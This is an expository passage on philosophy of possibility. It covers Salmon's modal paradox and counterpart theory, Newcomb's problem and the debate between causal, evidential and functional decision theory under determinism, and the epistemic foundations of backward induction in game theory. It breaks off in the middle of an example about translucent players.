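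Chen thinks that quantum mechanics can also make the Past Hypothesis exact. *The Wentaculus* (2022) proposes a law that specifies one initial quantum state for the universe, represented by a *density matrix*. This matrix covers the whole region of low-entropy states and appears in the equations of motion, so its exact values affect what happens, as the value of the gravitational constant does. If this theory is true, the vagueness came from classical physics, and whether the laws are exact depends on which laws our world has.

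### An edge that moves with the starting point

The edge of metaphysical possibility is also unclear, at least for claims about particular things, such as which wood a table could have come from. *The Logic of What Might Have Been* (Salmon 1989) develops an idea of Hugh Chandler's into the argument against principle 4 that Murray and Wilson resist.

Salmon calls the table Woody. Suppose it came from 100 pieces of wood and could have come from wood that differed in up to 30 pieces, but no more. Let m′ be the original wood with 30 pieces replaced, and let m be m′ with 30 more of the original pieces replaced.

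1. Woody could have come from m′, which differs from the original wood in 30 pieces.
2. Woody could not have come from m, which differs from the original in 60.
3. If Woody had come from m′, it could have come from any wood that differed from m′ in up to 30 pieces, and m is such wood.
4. So it is possibly possible that Woody came from m, but it isn't possible.

It is therefore necessary that Woody didn't come from m, but not necessarily necessary. The same numbers also give a counterexample to another principle of S5, that whatever is possible is necessarily possible. Let m″ be the result of replacing a different 30 of the original pieces. Woody could have come from m″, but m″ differs from m′ in 60 pieces, so if Woody had come from m″, it could not have come from m′. Salmon suggests that the correct logic of metaphysical possibility may be no stronger than T.

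Salmon's argument accepts that there is a limit, and adds only that we should measure it from whatever wood the table came from. The puzzle about how many grains make a heap is different, because it assumes that one grain never makes a difference, and everyone has to reject that assumption somehow. Salmon's limit needn't be sharp. If any limit from 25 to 35 pieces is reasonable, a difference of 40 is too large for one step on every precisification, but two steps can cover at least 50, so Principle 4 fails wherever we put the limit.

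Anyone who keeps principle 4 and accepts the other steps must even accept that Woody could have come from entirely different wood, because four steps of up to 30 pieces each are enough to replace all 100. This is a version of *Chisholm's paradox*, named after the philosopher Roderick Chisholm.

Lewis objected in 1986 that Salmon's solution only ignores the awkward worlds. If there is a world where Woody comes from m, we seem to have no right to leave it out and call such things impossible. Salmon answers that not every complete way for things to be is a way things *might have been*. For example, on one complete way for things to be, Nathan Salmon is a credit card account, and nobody should call that metaphysically possible. A world where Woody comes from m is also impossible, but it would have been possible if Woody had come from m′. Salmon replies that it is his critics who ignore worlds,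 and he calls their method the "ostrich approach", because they consider only what is possible from the actual world and so can't describe what would have been possible if another world had been actual.

That answer commits Salmon to impossible worlds, and to treating metaphysical possibility as one restricted kind among others. Lewis's own theory avoids both commitments. On his view, nothing exists in more than one world, and Woody could have come from different wood if another world contains a sufficiently similar table, a *counterpart* of Woody, that came from different wood. Since similarity isn't transitive, a counterpart of a counterpart of Woody may not be a counterpart of Woody. Principle 4 then fails for claims about the table, even though no world has been left out of the set. Ramachandran (2020) argues in *Chisholm's Modal Paradox(es) and Counterpart Theory* that rejecting principle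 4 in Salmon's way doesn't resolve the paradox, and that a satisfactory solution needs counterparts, even for people who don't believe other worlds are concrete.

Sarah-Jane Leslie objects that what is essential to a thing must be the same in every world where the thing exists, so the limit can't vary from world to world. In *Modal paradox II*, Salmón (2021) constructs an argument for Leslie's claim and finds a fallacy in that argument.

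Cian Dorr, John Hawthorne and Juhani Yli-Vakkuri, who published a book on such puzzles in 2021, keep principle 4. Bricker (2023), in a review of *The Bounds of Possibility*, sets out their version of the paradox. Applied to Woody, its main premises are these:

- *Tolerance*: Woody could have come from slightly different wood.
- *Non-contingency*: if Woody is tolerant in this way, it is necessarily so.
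- *Iteration*: whatever is possibly possible is possible.

Together they imply that Woody could have come from entirely different wood, given the uncontroversial fourth premise that two similar batches of wood are necessarily similar. Iteration is principle 4 stated in terms of possibility. The three philosophers defend it by arguing that metaphysical necessity is the broadest kind of necessity. If Iteration failed, being necessarily necessary would be stricter than being necessary, and so would be a broader kind of necessity. They usually reject Non-contingency instead, holding that Woody is tolerant but that in some possible worlds it isn't.

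If the table Woody could easily have been intolerant, people who call it tolerant seem to be right only by luck. The reply to this difficulty is that in a nearby world where Woody is intolerant, people use the name "Woody" for a different object, which occupies the same place and *is* tolerant. So there must be a great many objects wherever there is a table, all alike except in what they could have been. Only one of them is a table, and which one it is depends on surprisingly remote facts.

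Bricker prefers counterparts, which give one table many possible histories without adding objects to the room. He also thinks that ordinary judgement counts against Iteration. Suppose that you could have had one different parent but not two. It seems natural to say that if you had had a different mother, you could have had a different father as well. He denies that a failure of Iteration would make metaphysical necessity less broad, because on his version of counterpart theory "necessarily" always covers every possible world, while which tables count as Woody's counterparts changes from one world to the next.

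In *Alethic modalities*, Salmón (2024) argues directly against the claim that metaphysical necessity is the broadest kind. He says that a prominent argument for this claim, from Dorr, Hawthorne and Yli-Vakkuri, depends on treating being gold and being made of atoms with 79 protons as the same property, and he thinks they are different. If metaphysical necessity isn't the broadest kind, the main reason for keeping Iteration is gone, and Woody's limit can move without requiring many other objects.

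## Which worlds should a decision-maker consider?

Someone deciding what to do compares worlds where she does one thing with worlds where she does another. The best choice can depend on which worlds she includes, even when her aims and evidence stay the same.

### States, options and small worlds

A decision problem has *options*, the acts open to the decision-maker, and *states*, the ways things might be that affect how those acts turn out. An option and a state together determine an outcome. On the standard theory, the decision-maker gives each state a probability and each outcome a *utility*, a number for how much she values it. An option's *expected utility* is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and she should choose an option with the highest expected utility. This theory gives likely worlds more weight than unlikely ones, whereas the definitions of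 necessity and possibility do not.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who gave the theory its classic form in 1954, defined a state as a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. Taken literally, this would make each state close to a complete possible world. People would also have to choose among policies for the rest of their lives, because what is worth doing now depends on what they will do later. Savage thought nobody could plan even a picnic this way. He held that people can manage only *small worlds*, coarse descriptions that group together worlds differing only in ways the decision-maker ignores. He admitted he had no general rule for choosing them.

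His best-known example shows what can go wrong. A cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has one egg left, which may be rotten. Suppose the utility of an omelette is the number of eggs in it, washing an extra saucer reduces utility by 0.1, and the egg has a 5 percent chance of being rotten.

| Option | Egg is good (95%) | Egg is rotten (5%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 6 | 0 | 5.70 |
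| Break it into a saucer first | 5.9 | 4.9 | 5.85 |
| Throw it away | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |

A cook who forgets that eggs can be rotten compares only the numbers in the first column and uses the bowl. If she also considers the second state, the saucer is better. With these utilities, she can safely ignore rotten eggs only if fewer than one in fifty are rotten.

Grouping the worlds badly can also mislead her. Suppose she takes "the omelette is ruined" and "the omelette is fine" as her states. In either state she is better off without a saucer to wash, so using the bowl seems to *dominate* using the saucer, or be better in every state. The argument fails because using the bowl might itself ruin the omelette. Dominance is a good guide only if the states don't depend on the choice. *Decision Theory* credits Richard Jeffrey with a theory that is more flexible than Savage's and allows the probability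 of a state to differ from one option to another. But a state can depend on a choice in more than one sense.

### Newcomb's problem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take just the opaque box or both boxes. Yesterday a predictor put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Whichever option you consider, you are 99 percent confident that she predicted correctly.

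| Option | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Jeffrey's theory, *evidential decision theory*, uses the probability of each state given the act. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, works out the values, taking each dollar to be worth one unit:

- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
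- Both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The theory therefore recommends taking one box, and it would do so whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time.

*Causal decision theory* holds that only what your choice can influence should count in its favour. Your choice can't influence what the predictor did yesterday. So if p is your probability that the million is there, you should use the same p for both options:

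- One box: p × 1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes is better by 1,000, whatever p is. Kment adds that if you could see into the opaque box, you would take both boxes whatever you saw. So you already know what a better-informed version of yourself would choose, and it seems odd not to choose the same.

The two theories differ in how they weigh the worlds where the predictor is wrong. Evidential theory gives them 1 percent of the weight under each option. Causal theory compares each world where you take one box with a world where you take both and the contents are the same. The prediction is wrong in one world in each pair, but both worlds count equally.

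One-boxers point out that they get rich and two-boxers don't. Lewis replies in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that two-boxers never had the chance of a million, because the predictor had reserved the riches for people who choose irrationally. But he concedes that this reply won't persuade one-boxers. Suppose the predictor announces that she will now reward whichever choice is irrational according to evidential theory. Once you believe her, that choice is excellent evidence that you will be rich, which makes it rational according to evidential theory, so the story is contradictory. One-boxers therefore can't describe a case where they would expect to be poorer for being rational by their own standard, and Lewis calls the result a standoff.

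### Keeping the prediction right

Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, defends taking one box by choosing different worlds as the closest. According to *Against Newcomb* (2025), a blog post, Horgan starts from Lewis's view that counterfactuals are vague. Lewis allows backtracking from a changed present to a changed past in special contexts, and Horgan thinks Newcomb's problem is one of them.

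Suppose that you in fact take both boxes and the opaque one is empty. To find out what you would have got by taking one box, you have to decide what to keep from the actual world:

| What stays the same | The prediction in the closest world | What you would have got |
|---|---|---|
| The contents of the opaque box | wrong | $0 |
| The match between prediction and act | right | $1,000,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, Lewis considers worlds where the boxes contain what they actually contain, while Horgan considers worlds where the prediction matches your choice. If the match is held fixed, taking one box would bring you a million dollars and taking both would bring you a thousand, so you should take one.

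Horgan later defended this choice with the idea of *act-independent knowledge*, which is knowledge that doesn't rely on evidence about which act you will perform. The predictor's record is evidence that the prediction and your act will match, but it doesn't show what either will be. Horgan infers that you may disregard the worlds where they don't match. He also argues that if the predictor never errs, you have no power to make her wrong, so the only results you can bring about are a thousand and a million. A two-boxer can similarly argue that you have no power over what is in the box, so taking both will get you an extra thousand. Horgan couldn't show that one argument defeats the other, and he eventually called the problem a "deep antinomy of practical reason", a conflict between two principles that are both part of being rational.

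*Against Newcomb* objects that nobody could have the knowledge Horgan describes, because you could learn that the prediction matches your act only by learning what each one is. That seems wrong. If someone has just synchronised two clocks, you can know that they agree without knowing what time it is.

Causal theorists have a better objection, which is that the same reasoning leads to bad decisions in other cases. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that smoking doesn't cause lung disease, and that an inherited predisposition causes both. Suppose he was right and you would enjoy smoking. If we consider only worlds where the predisposition and the habit go together, then if you smoked, you would have had the predisposition, so it seems you shouldn't smoke. But not smoking wouldn't protect your lungs, and you would be giving up a harmless pleasure.

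One-boxers usually answer with the *tickle defence*. The predisposition makes people smoke by giving them an urge to, and you already know whether you have the urge. Your choice then gives you no further evidence about the predisposition, so there is no match between the two left to preserve. Newcomb's predictor may be different, because her forecast is supposed to be reliable even given everything you know about your own desires. José Luis Bermúdez thinks the defence works against every supposed real-life example. If he is right, Newcomb's problem has no practical counterpart.

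Two-boxers evaluate the choice with a different kind of counterfactual. Lewis reports that ordinary counterfactuals persuade them and backtracking ones don't. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who developed an early version of causal decision theory, also use counterfactuals that don't backtrack. *Two-boxing is irrational* doubts that ordinary English counterfactuals always avoid backtracking. For example, we accept that someone who insists on eight hours' sleep would have gone to bed earlier if he had got up earlier. But the paper accepts Gibbard and Harper's stipulated meaning and attacks the aim that their counterfactuals describe.

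Once you have decided to take both boxes, you expect to get a thousand dollars. You can say only that you aim to get more than you *would* get by taking one box. You can't say that you aim to get as much money as possible, because you accept that you will almost certainly get more if you take one. According to the paper, an aim like this can justify an act only if it gives you a further aim that you can state without "would". For example, a negotiator may want to do better than his rival would have done. If he thinks the rival would have made a million, he can simply aim to make more than a million. Someone who takes both boxes has no such further aim.

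A two-boxer could answer that she wants the thousand dollars in the transparent box and won't get it by taking one box, but this isn't a separate aim if she cares only about her total. Her better reply is to reject the principle. People choosing between two routes to work want to arrive earlier than they would by the other route, and it is unclear why that aim needs further support.

John Martin Fischer tried to end the dispute by arguing that two-boxers can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still rely on dominance. In *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, Carlson (1998) argues that this attempt fails. If he is right, two-boxers can't avoid the question of which worlds to compare.

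### When the past and the laws leave only one act

Under determinism, the actual past and the laws together exclude every act but one. Whatever you do, a world where you do something else must differ from ours in its past or break our laws. Dorr (2016), in *Against Counterfactual Miracles*, presents the difficulty as an argument about blinking. Suppose that determinism is true and you didn't blink just now. Each of these claims seems right:

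1. If you had blinked, the distant past would have been exactly the same.
2. If you had blinked, the laws of nature would still have held.
3. Whatever follows from things that would have been true would also have been true.

But the past and the laws entail that you didn't blink. So if you had blinked, you wouldn't have blinked, which is absurd.

Lewis rejects the second claim, since he allows a small miracle just before the blink. Dorr rejects the first and keeps only an approximate match with the past, which is enough for most everyday reasoning. "If John had skipped breakfast, it would have been the first time in months" needs a past in which John ate breakfast every day, but it doesn't matter if a few molecules in his toast were in different places.

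Lewis doubted that any lawful world could stay almost the same as ours for long, because small differences grow. Dorr replies that the deterministic theories physicists take seriously are *continuous*, meaning that a small enough change to the initial state produces only a small change at every later time up to a chosen date. So for any finite stretch of the past, some lawful world matches ours as closely as we like. Continuity alone doesn't guarantee that one of these worlds contains the blink, but because small differences grow, one that is too small to notice for centuries may eventually produce it.

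For most decisions, it makes no difference whether the alternative worlds contain tiny miracles or slightly different pasts, but Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential decision theory, designed bets for which it matters.

### Betting on the laws

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, gives a simple version of the first bet. Let D be the proposition that certain deterministic laws hold without exception. You think D is more likely true than false. You endorse D by raising your hand and deny it by keeping your hand down. You get 1 if you endorse a truth or deny a falsehood, and 0 otherwise. You have no influence over whether D is true, so surely you should raise your hand.

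Causal theory with small miracles disagrees. Suppose that D is true and you raise your hand. In the closest world where you keep it down, the past is the same and a small miracle stops your arm. D is false in that world because its laws have an exception there, so your denial is correct. The other cases work out as follows:

| The actual world | What raising your hand would get you | What keeping it down would get you |
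|---|---|---|
| D is true and you raise your hand | 1 | 1 |
| D is true and you keep it down | 0 | 0 |
| D is false | 0 | 1 |

Keeping your hand down is never worse than raising it, and it is better if D is false. So the theory implies that you should deny D even if you are 99 percent sure of it.

### Betting on the past

For Ahmed's second bet, suppose you are certain of determinism. Let P be the proposition that the state of the universe yesterday, together with our actual laws, excludes your raising your arm now. Kment uses these payoffs:

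| Option | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

You cannot influence what happened yesterday, so causal theory with small miracles gives P the same probability p under both options. Raising your arm is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and keeping it down is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10, so raising it is better by $9.

But you know that P is true if you keep your arm down and false if you raise it. So if you raise it, you will lose $1 and never win the $10, and if you keep it down, you will win $1. Ahmed and Kment conclude that you should keep it down. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, Ahmed's 2013 article on this kind of problem argues that causal theory can avoid the problem only by a change that entails *incompatibilism*, the view that nobody is free if determinism is true.

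Elga is drawn to the opposite answer. In his version, H is the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that you raise your hand now. You strongly want H to be true, and you slightly prefer to keep your hand down. H corresponds to the million in the box in Newcomb's problem, and keeping your hand down to taking the extra thousand. Anyone who takes both boxes in that problem therefore seems committed to keeping the hand down here.

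Elga proves that no theory of a very broad kind can recommend this and also recommend endorsing D in the first bet. The theories in question value an option by supposing that you take it, adjusting your probabilities accordingly, and working out the expected utility. They include evidential theory and the best-known causal ones. Let R be your probabilities when you suppose that you raise your hand, and K your probabilities when you suppose that you keep it down. The contradiction takes four steps:

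1. R(D) ≤ R(H), because if D is true and you raise your hand, the state of the world in 1900 led to it by law.
2. R(H) ≤ K(H). Otherwise, if you cared enough about H, raising your hand would be the better option in the bet on the past.
3. K(H) ≤ K(not D), because if H is true and you keep your hand down, D must be false.
4. K(not D) < R(D), because raising your hand is the better option in the bet on the laws.

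Together these imply that R(D) is less than itself.

Similar reasoning shows that you can't hold your opinions about both the past and the laws fixed. If you are 90 percent confident of D whichever act you suppose, then by the first step H is at least 90 percent likely if you suppose you raise your hand, and by the third step H is at most 10 percent likely if you suppose you keep it down. So your opinion about 1900 has to depend on which act you suppose.

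### What each response holds fixed

The main responses differ in what they keep from the actual world when they evaluate an option:

| What the theory keeps | Bet on the laws | Ahmed's bet on the past |
|---|---|---|
| The past exactly, with a small miracle | deny D | raise your arm |
| The laws exactly and the past approximately | endorse D | keep it down |
| The past exactly, but outcomes known to break the laws don't count | needs a further rule | keep it down |
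| The past and the laws, on the assumption that they allow the option | usually endorse D | keep it down |

Some causal decision theorists reject the question. James Joyce argues that if each state settles which act you perform, you are finding out what you will do rather than choosing. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, reply with a bet that has three such states. In two of them, the laws ensure that you take the first option, which loses 100 in one and wins 200 in the other. In the third, they ensure that you take the second option, which wins 100. Barbara is practically certain that she is in the state where the first option loses, and Ian that he is in the one where it wins. It seems clear that Ian should take the first option and Barbara the second, but on Joyce's view there is no advice to give either of them.

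A decision theory based on Dorr's counterfactuals holds the laws of nature fixed. If you raised your arm, yesterday would have been very slightly different, in a way that led to your raising it, so P would have been false. The theory therefore gives Ahmed's answers in both bets. It has to reject the dominance argument in Elga's version, though Elga thinks the theory's supporters could excuse this by noting that it is strange to care about the state of the world in 1900.

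Kment shows that the problem returns if we change the bet slightly, replacing P with the proposition that the laws, whatever they are, exclude raising your arm when combined with yesterday *as it actually was*. This proposition is about the actual yesterday, so a slightly different yesterday wouldn't affect its truth. If the laws also stay the same, its truth doesn't depend on what you do, and raising your arm is again better by $9, even though you are still certain to lose $1 if you raise it.

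Sandgren and Williamson accept Lewis's small miracles but hold that a decision-maker shouldn't count on them. In their example, Simone can bet on a proposition about the past that she thinks is 99 percent likely. If it is true, she wins a car worth $10,000, and if it is false, she loses $10. But she knows that if it is true, the laws ensure that she won't bet. Under ordinary causal decision theory, the bet is worth 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10, or $9,899.90. Sandgren and Williamson instead exclude the outcome where she bets and wins, because it would break a law, and divide its probability among the remaining outcomes of betting. The only one is losing $10, so she should refuse.

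Their theory still recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Even if determinism is true, you don't know which outcomes would break a law, so you exclude none. Elga notes, however, that they don't intend the theory to handle the bet on the laws by itself. They also leave open what to do when someone is 99 percent sure that an outcome would break a law. If the theory excludes outcomes only when the person is certain, the slightest doubt can reverse its advice. But if 99 percent is enough, they have to explain why an outcome should be excluded at 99 percent and not at 98.99 percent.

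Kment holds fixed everything that your decision doesn't causally affect, including the laws and the past. You evaluate each option on the assumption that those facts allow it. In Ahmed's bet, they allow you to raise your arm only if P is false, so raising it is worth −$1. This method gives the same values as evidential theory if you are certain that the past and the laws settle your act, the same values as causal theory if you are certain that they don't, and a weighted average of the two if you are unsure.

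So in Newcomb's problem, someone who is sure that the past and the laws of nature settle her choice should take one box, and someone who is sure they don't should take both. This is hard to accept, since both have the same evidence about the predictor's accuracy.

The theory also gives a surprising answer to a variant of the bet on the laws. Suppose that exactly one of three hypotheses is true:

| Hypothesis | Probability | Is the deterministic law L true? | What the facts allow |
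|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | yes | only denying L |
| Second | 10% | yes | only asserting L |
| Third | 30% | no | either (asserting L has a 1 in 7 chance) |

You are 70 percent confident of L. But you can assert L only if the second or third hypothesis is true, and given that one of those is true, the probability of L is 10/40, or 1/4. You can deny L only if the first or third is true, and given that one of those is true, the probability that L is false is 30/90, or 1/3. Kment therefore tells you to deny L, and finds this plausible on reflection.

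Suppose 1,000 people face this choice in the stated proportions. About 143 assert L, and 100 of them are right. About 857 deny it, and only 257 of them are right. So 70 percent of the asserters are right, compared with 30 percent of the deniers. Kment would reply, as Lewis did to the one-boxers, that asserting L is only evidence of being in a good position. But the good position here is just living in a world where L is true, and you already think you probably do.

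We could let context settle what stays fixed, instead of choosing one rule for every decision. Elga sketches a theory that keeps the laws fixed in the bet on the laws and the past fixed in the bet on the past, which gives the answer he wants in each case. Calum McNamara has since developed a causal theory that takes the context-dependence of counterfactuals seriously. Mixed cases are difficult for this approach. If raising your hand both endorses D and affects how much you gain from H, you need to keep your opinions about D and H at once. Elga's argument shows that you can't do this if you think D is more likely than not.

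Melissa Fusco questions whether the two bets must be evaluated with the same probabilities. As you become more inclined to raise your hand, your opinions about the past and the laws may change, because your inclination is evidence about them. The two bets offer different rewards, so they may leave you with different inclinations and therefore different probabilities, but Elga's proof requires the probabilities to be the same. This helps someone who deliberates in stages and updates as she goes, though it is less clear how it helps someone who has to decide at once.

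J. Dmitri Gallow wants to keep both the past and the laws, so he has proposed an account of counterfactuals on which, if you had chosen differently, no law would have been broken and the universe would have begun in the same way. Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that this rescues causal decision theory. One obstacle is Ahmed's bet on the past. If neither the past nor the laws would have been different, P would have been true or false whatever you did, and raising your arm again looks $9 better.

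### Supposing the impossible

There may be no possible world in which the past, the laws and the act are all as we suppose them. Daniel Nolan and Schwarz have considered accepting this and allowing counterfactuals to concern impossible worlds as well. In the bet on the laws, you could then suppose a world with the actual past and exceptionless deterministic laws in which you still do what that past and those laws together rule out.

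Counting impossible worlds blocks Elga's proof. The first step assumes that D can't be true in a world where you raise your hand and H is false, and the third assumes that D can't be true in a world where you keep it down and H is true. Both are assumptions about possible worlds. If impossible worlds count too, you can keep your opinions about the past and the laws, endorse D in the first bet and follow dominance in the second. But you must then also raise your arm in Ahmed's bet, because doing so would win you $10 in an impossible world.

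To work, the proposal must add impossible worlds and rank some of them closer to ours than some possible ones. On Nolan's ranking, every possible world is closer than any impossible one, so the closest world where you raise your hand is always a possible one, with a slightly different past or a small miracle. But with that change to the ranking, the third of Dorr's claims fails even for ordinary suppositions such as blinking, and we can no longer rely on inferring consequences from what we suppose.

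*Functional decision theory* involves considering impossibilities for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), who proposed it, treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function. On their theory, an agent should ask which output would have the best results everywhere the function is computed. For example, two identical calculators that add 7 and 5 both display 12, although neither affects the other. If the sum had been 13, which is impossible, both would have displayed 13.

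A good predictor in Newcomb's problem may work out what your decision procedure will produce. The forum post *Newcomb's problem as an epistemic Rorschach test* explains that you are then choosing the output of an algorithm that the predictor has also modelled. If the output were "take one box", she would probably have foreseen it and put the million in the box, whereas she would probably have left the box empty if the output were "take both". So you should take one box. In Fisher's example you should still smoke, because an inherited predisposition doesn't run your decision procedure and wouldn't change with its output. The theory gives Horgan's answer about the boxes without preserving every correlation between acts and earlier events.

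Mathematics determines what a function outputs for a given input. If your procedure in fact recommends taking both boxes, that same procedure could not have recommended taking one, just as 7 and 5 could not have made 13. Functional decision theory therefore needs an account of suppositions that are true in no possible world.

Its advice also depends on which other facts would change along with the output. If 7 plus 5 were 13, would 8 plus 5 be 14, and would a child with seven apples and five pears have thirteen pieces of fruit? The calculator case is easy because we know which two displays we care about. It is harder to say what would change if the predictor uses a rough model that agrees with your procedure in most cases, or a survey of people who resemble you. Her forecast may be just as accurate, but she may not be computing the same function.

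Schwarz uses a case about having children to raise a further difficulty. You know that having a child would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than never have existed. You think your father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he might not have had you, so it recommends having a child. Yet you already know that you exist. This recommendation gives weight to worlds where you were never born, which nothing you do now could bring about. Supporters can reply that a procedure should do well across all the situations where people use it, but that is a different aim from doing well in the situation you know you are in.

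Elga concludes that the impossible-worlds proposals give up basic assumptions and need alternative foundations. The proposals need a rule for which impossible worlds to consider and how to weigh them. Functional theory also needs such a rule, which Yudkowsky and Soares leave as an open problem. They use a diagram to represent the connections between a function, the acts it produces and the forecasts that depend on it, but whoever draws the diagram has to judge which connections to include.

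## Which worlds should the players of a game consider?

In a game, the other players are still choosing, unlike Newcomb's predictor, who has finished her part before anyone opens a box. A player's best move may depend on what she expects the others to do, what they expect her to do, and so on. The worlds she considers must therefore differ in what people know as well as in what they do.

### States, knowledge and common knowledge

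Game theorists call possible worlds *states*. Unlike the states of a decision problem, the states of a game settle the players' own choices and their knowledge of one another. The standard model, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) traces to a 1976 paper by Robert Aumann, has these parts:

- a set of states
- for each state, a *strategy* for every player, which is a plan for each of her turns, including turns that play may never reach
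- for each player, a division of the states into *cells*, where she can't tell apart the states within a cell

A player *knows* a proposition at a state if it is true at every state in her cell. This is the definition of necessity, with the cell as the admissible set. Since the cells don't overlap and every state is in one of them, knowledge obeys S5. Players know only truths, know what they know, and know when they don't know something. Each player in the model must also know her own strategy, so her strategy is the same at every state in a cell.

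Pacuit and Roy (2012) illustrate this with a short game in *Epistemic Game Theory*. Ann and Bob take turns moving either down, which ends the game, or across, which continues it.

| Turn | Going down gives each player | Going across leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's first | 2 | Bob's turn |
| Bob's | 1 | Ann's last turn |
| Ann's last | 0 | the end, with 3 each |

Their model of the game has five states:

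| State | Ann's first turn | Bob's turn | Ann's last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | down | down | across |
| 2 | across | down | across |
| 3 | across | down | down |
| 4 | across | across | across |
| 5 | across | across | down |

Ann can tell all five states apart. Bob can tell all of them apart except states 2 and 3. At state 2, Ann would go across on her last turn, but Bob doesn't know this, because at state 3 she would go down.

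Everyone in a group may know something without knowing that the others know it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), each student arrives at a class knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else knows. Once a student mentions it aloud, it becomes *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

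A proposition is common knowledge if it is true at every state you can reach from the actual state in any number of steps. Each step can go to any state that is in the same cell as the current one for at least one player. From state 2 you can reach only states 2 and 3, and Bob goes down at both, so it is common knowledge that he would go down. From state 1 you can't reach any other state, so everything true there is common knowledge.

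### Backward induction

*Backward induction* solves a game by starting from the last turn. On her last turn, Ann can get 3 by going across or 0 by going down, so she goes across. Bob therefore gets 3 if he goes across and 1 if he goes down, so he goes across too. On her first turn, Ann then gets 3 if she goes across and 2 if she goes down, so she goes across. Both players therefore always go across, as they do at state 4.

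Aumann proved in 1995 that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, they all have the strategies that backward induction selects. The theorem covers finite games in which the players see every move and no relevant payoffs are tied. Apt and Simon (2022) set out Aumann's definition of rationality in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*. A player is rational if, at each of her turns, she doesn't know of another strategy that would give her more from that turn on. A player who knows little can meet this condition easily, but it applies even to turns that play won't reach.

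For Ann and Bob, the proof has three steps:

1. Ann is rational, so she would go across on her last turn.
2. Bob knows that Ann is rational, so he knows that going across would give him 3 rather than 1. Since he is rational, he would go across.
3. Ann knows that Bob is rational and that he knows she is. So she knows that going across on her first turn will give her 3 rather than 2, and she goes across.

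State 1 is consistent with the theorem. Ann goes down at once there, but Bob isn't rational in Aumann's sense, which applies to a player's plan even for a turn that never comes. Bob plans to go down on his turn, although he knows that Ann would go across afterwards and that his plan would leave him 2 worse off.

### A turn that never comes

Stalnaker thought it did matter. Calling Bob's plan rational means that he would be acting rationally if play reached him. Play doesn't reach him at state 1, so this claim is a counterfactual, and we have to evaluate it at the closest state where play does reach him.

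Suppose this state is state 2, where Ann's first move is different and all later moves are the same. At state 2, Bob can't rule out state 3, where Ann would go down on her last turn and leave him with nothing. He doesn't know that going across would be better, so it is rational for him to go down and take 1.

Ann also passes Stalnaker's test at state 1. On her first turn she knows that Bob would go down, so she takes 2 rather than 1. The closest state where play reaches her last turn is state 4, and there she goes across, as she should. So both players are rational at state 1, and this is common knowledge because neither considers any other state possible. Yet each gets 2, while backward induction would have given each of them 3.

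*Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* (Halpern 2003) describes a 1998 conference round table at which game theorists and philosophers spent two and a half hours on backward induction. In a 2001 paper, Halpern showed that Aumann and Stalnaker had both proved what they claimed, and that they differed only over the counterfactual. His model adds a selection function, like the one in Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, which picks the closest state where play reaches a given turn. The model keeps two of Stalnaker's conditions. Play must reach the turn at the selected state, and if play reaches the turn at the actual state, the selected state must be the actual one. The model also requires that the players' strategies from that turn on be the same at the selected state as at the actual state.

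Stalnaker's example meets all three conditions. Halpern's fourth condition excludes it and restores Aumann's conclusion. Under this condition, if a player at the selected state thinks the game might continue in a certain way from that turn, she already thought so at the actual state. Bob violates it because he is certain at state 1 that Ann would go across on her last turn, but he isn't certain of this at state 2.

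The dispute is about whether Bob may lose confidence in Ann when she surprises him. At state 1, Ann knows that Bob would go down, so it would be a mistake for her to go across, and someone who has made one mistake may make another. But Bob could also suppose that Ann went across because she expected him to go across too. In that case her move was sensible, and he has no reason to think she will choose 0 over 3 on her last turn.

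The second explanation fits an approach that Pacuit and Roy describe as dominant. A player has a *strong belief* in another's rationality if she keeps it until she learns something that contradicts it. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi showed in 2002 that if the players are rational and have common strong belief in rationality, they reach the backward induction outcome. Ann's surprising move doesn't contradict her rationality, so Bob should go across. This seems the better way for Bob to reason, but it requires an extra assumption about how people change their minds, because what the players know at the actual state doesn't settle what they would think after a surprise.

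*Rationality and knowledge in game theory* lists several writers who drew the more drastic conclusion that common knowledge of rationality is problematic or even inconsistent in games where players take turns.

### When changing your move might change mine

In many games, the players choose without seeing what the others do. Game theorists usually assume that if one player had chosen differently, the others would still have made the same choices. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, drop this assumption. Their players are *translucent*, meaning that a player may think that if she changed her strategy, the others would notice and change theirs.

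In their main example, each of two firms decides whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a larger penalty p. If r is 1 and p is 20, a firm's payoffs are these:

| | The other firm cooperates | The other firm sues |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | −20 |
| Sue | 1 | −19 |

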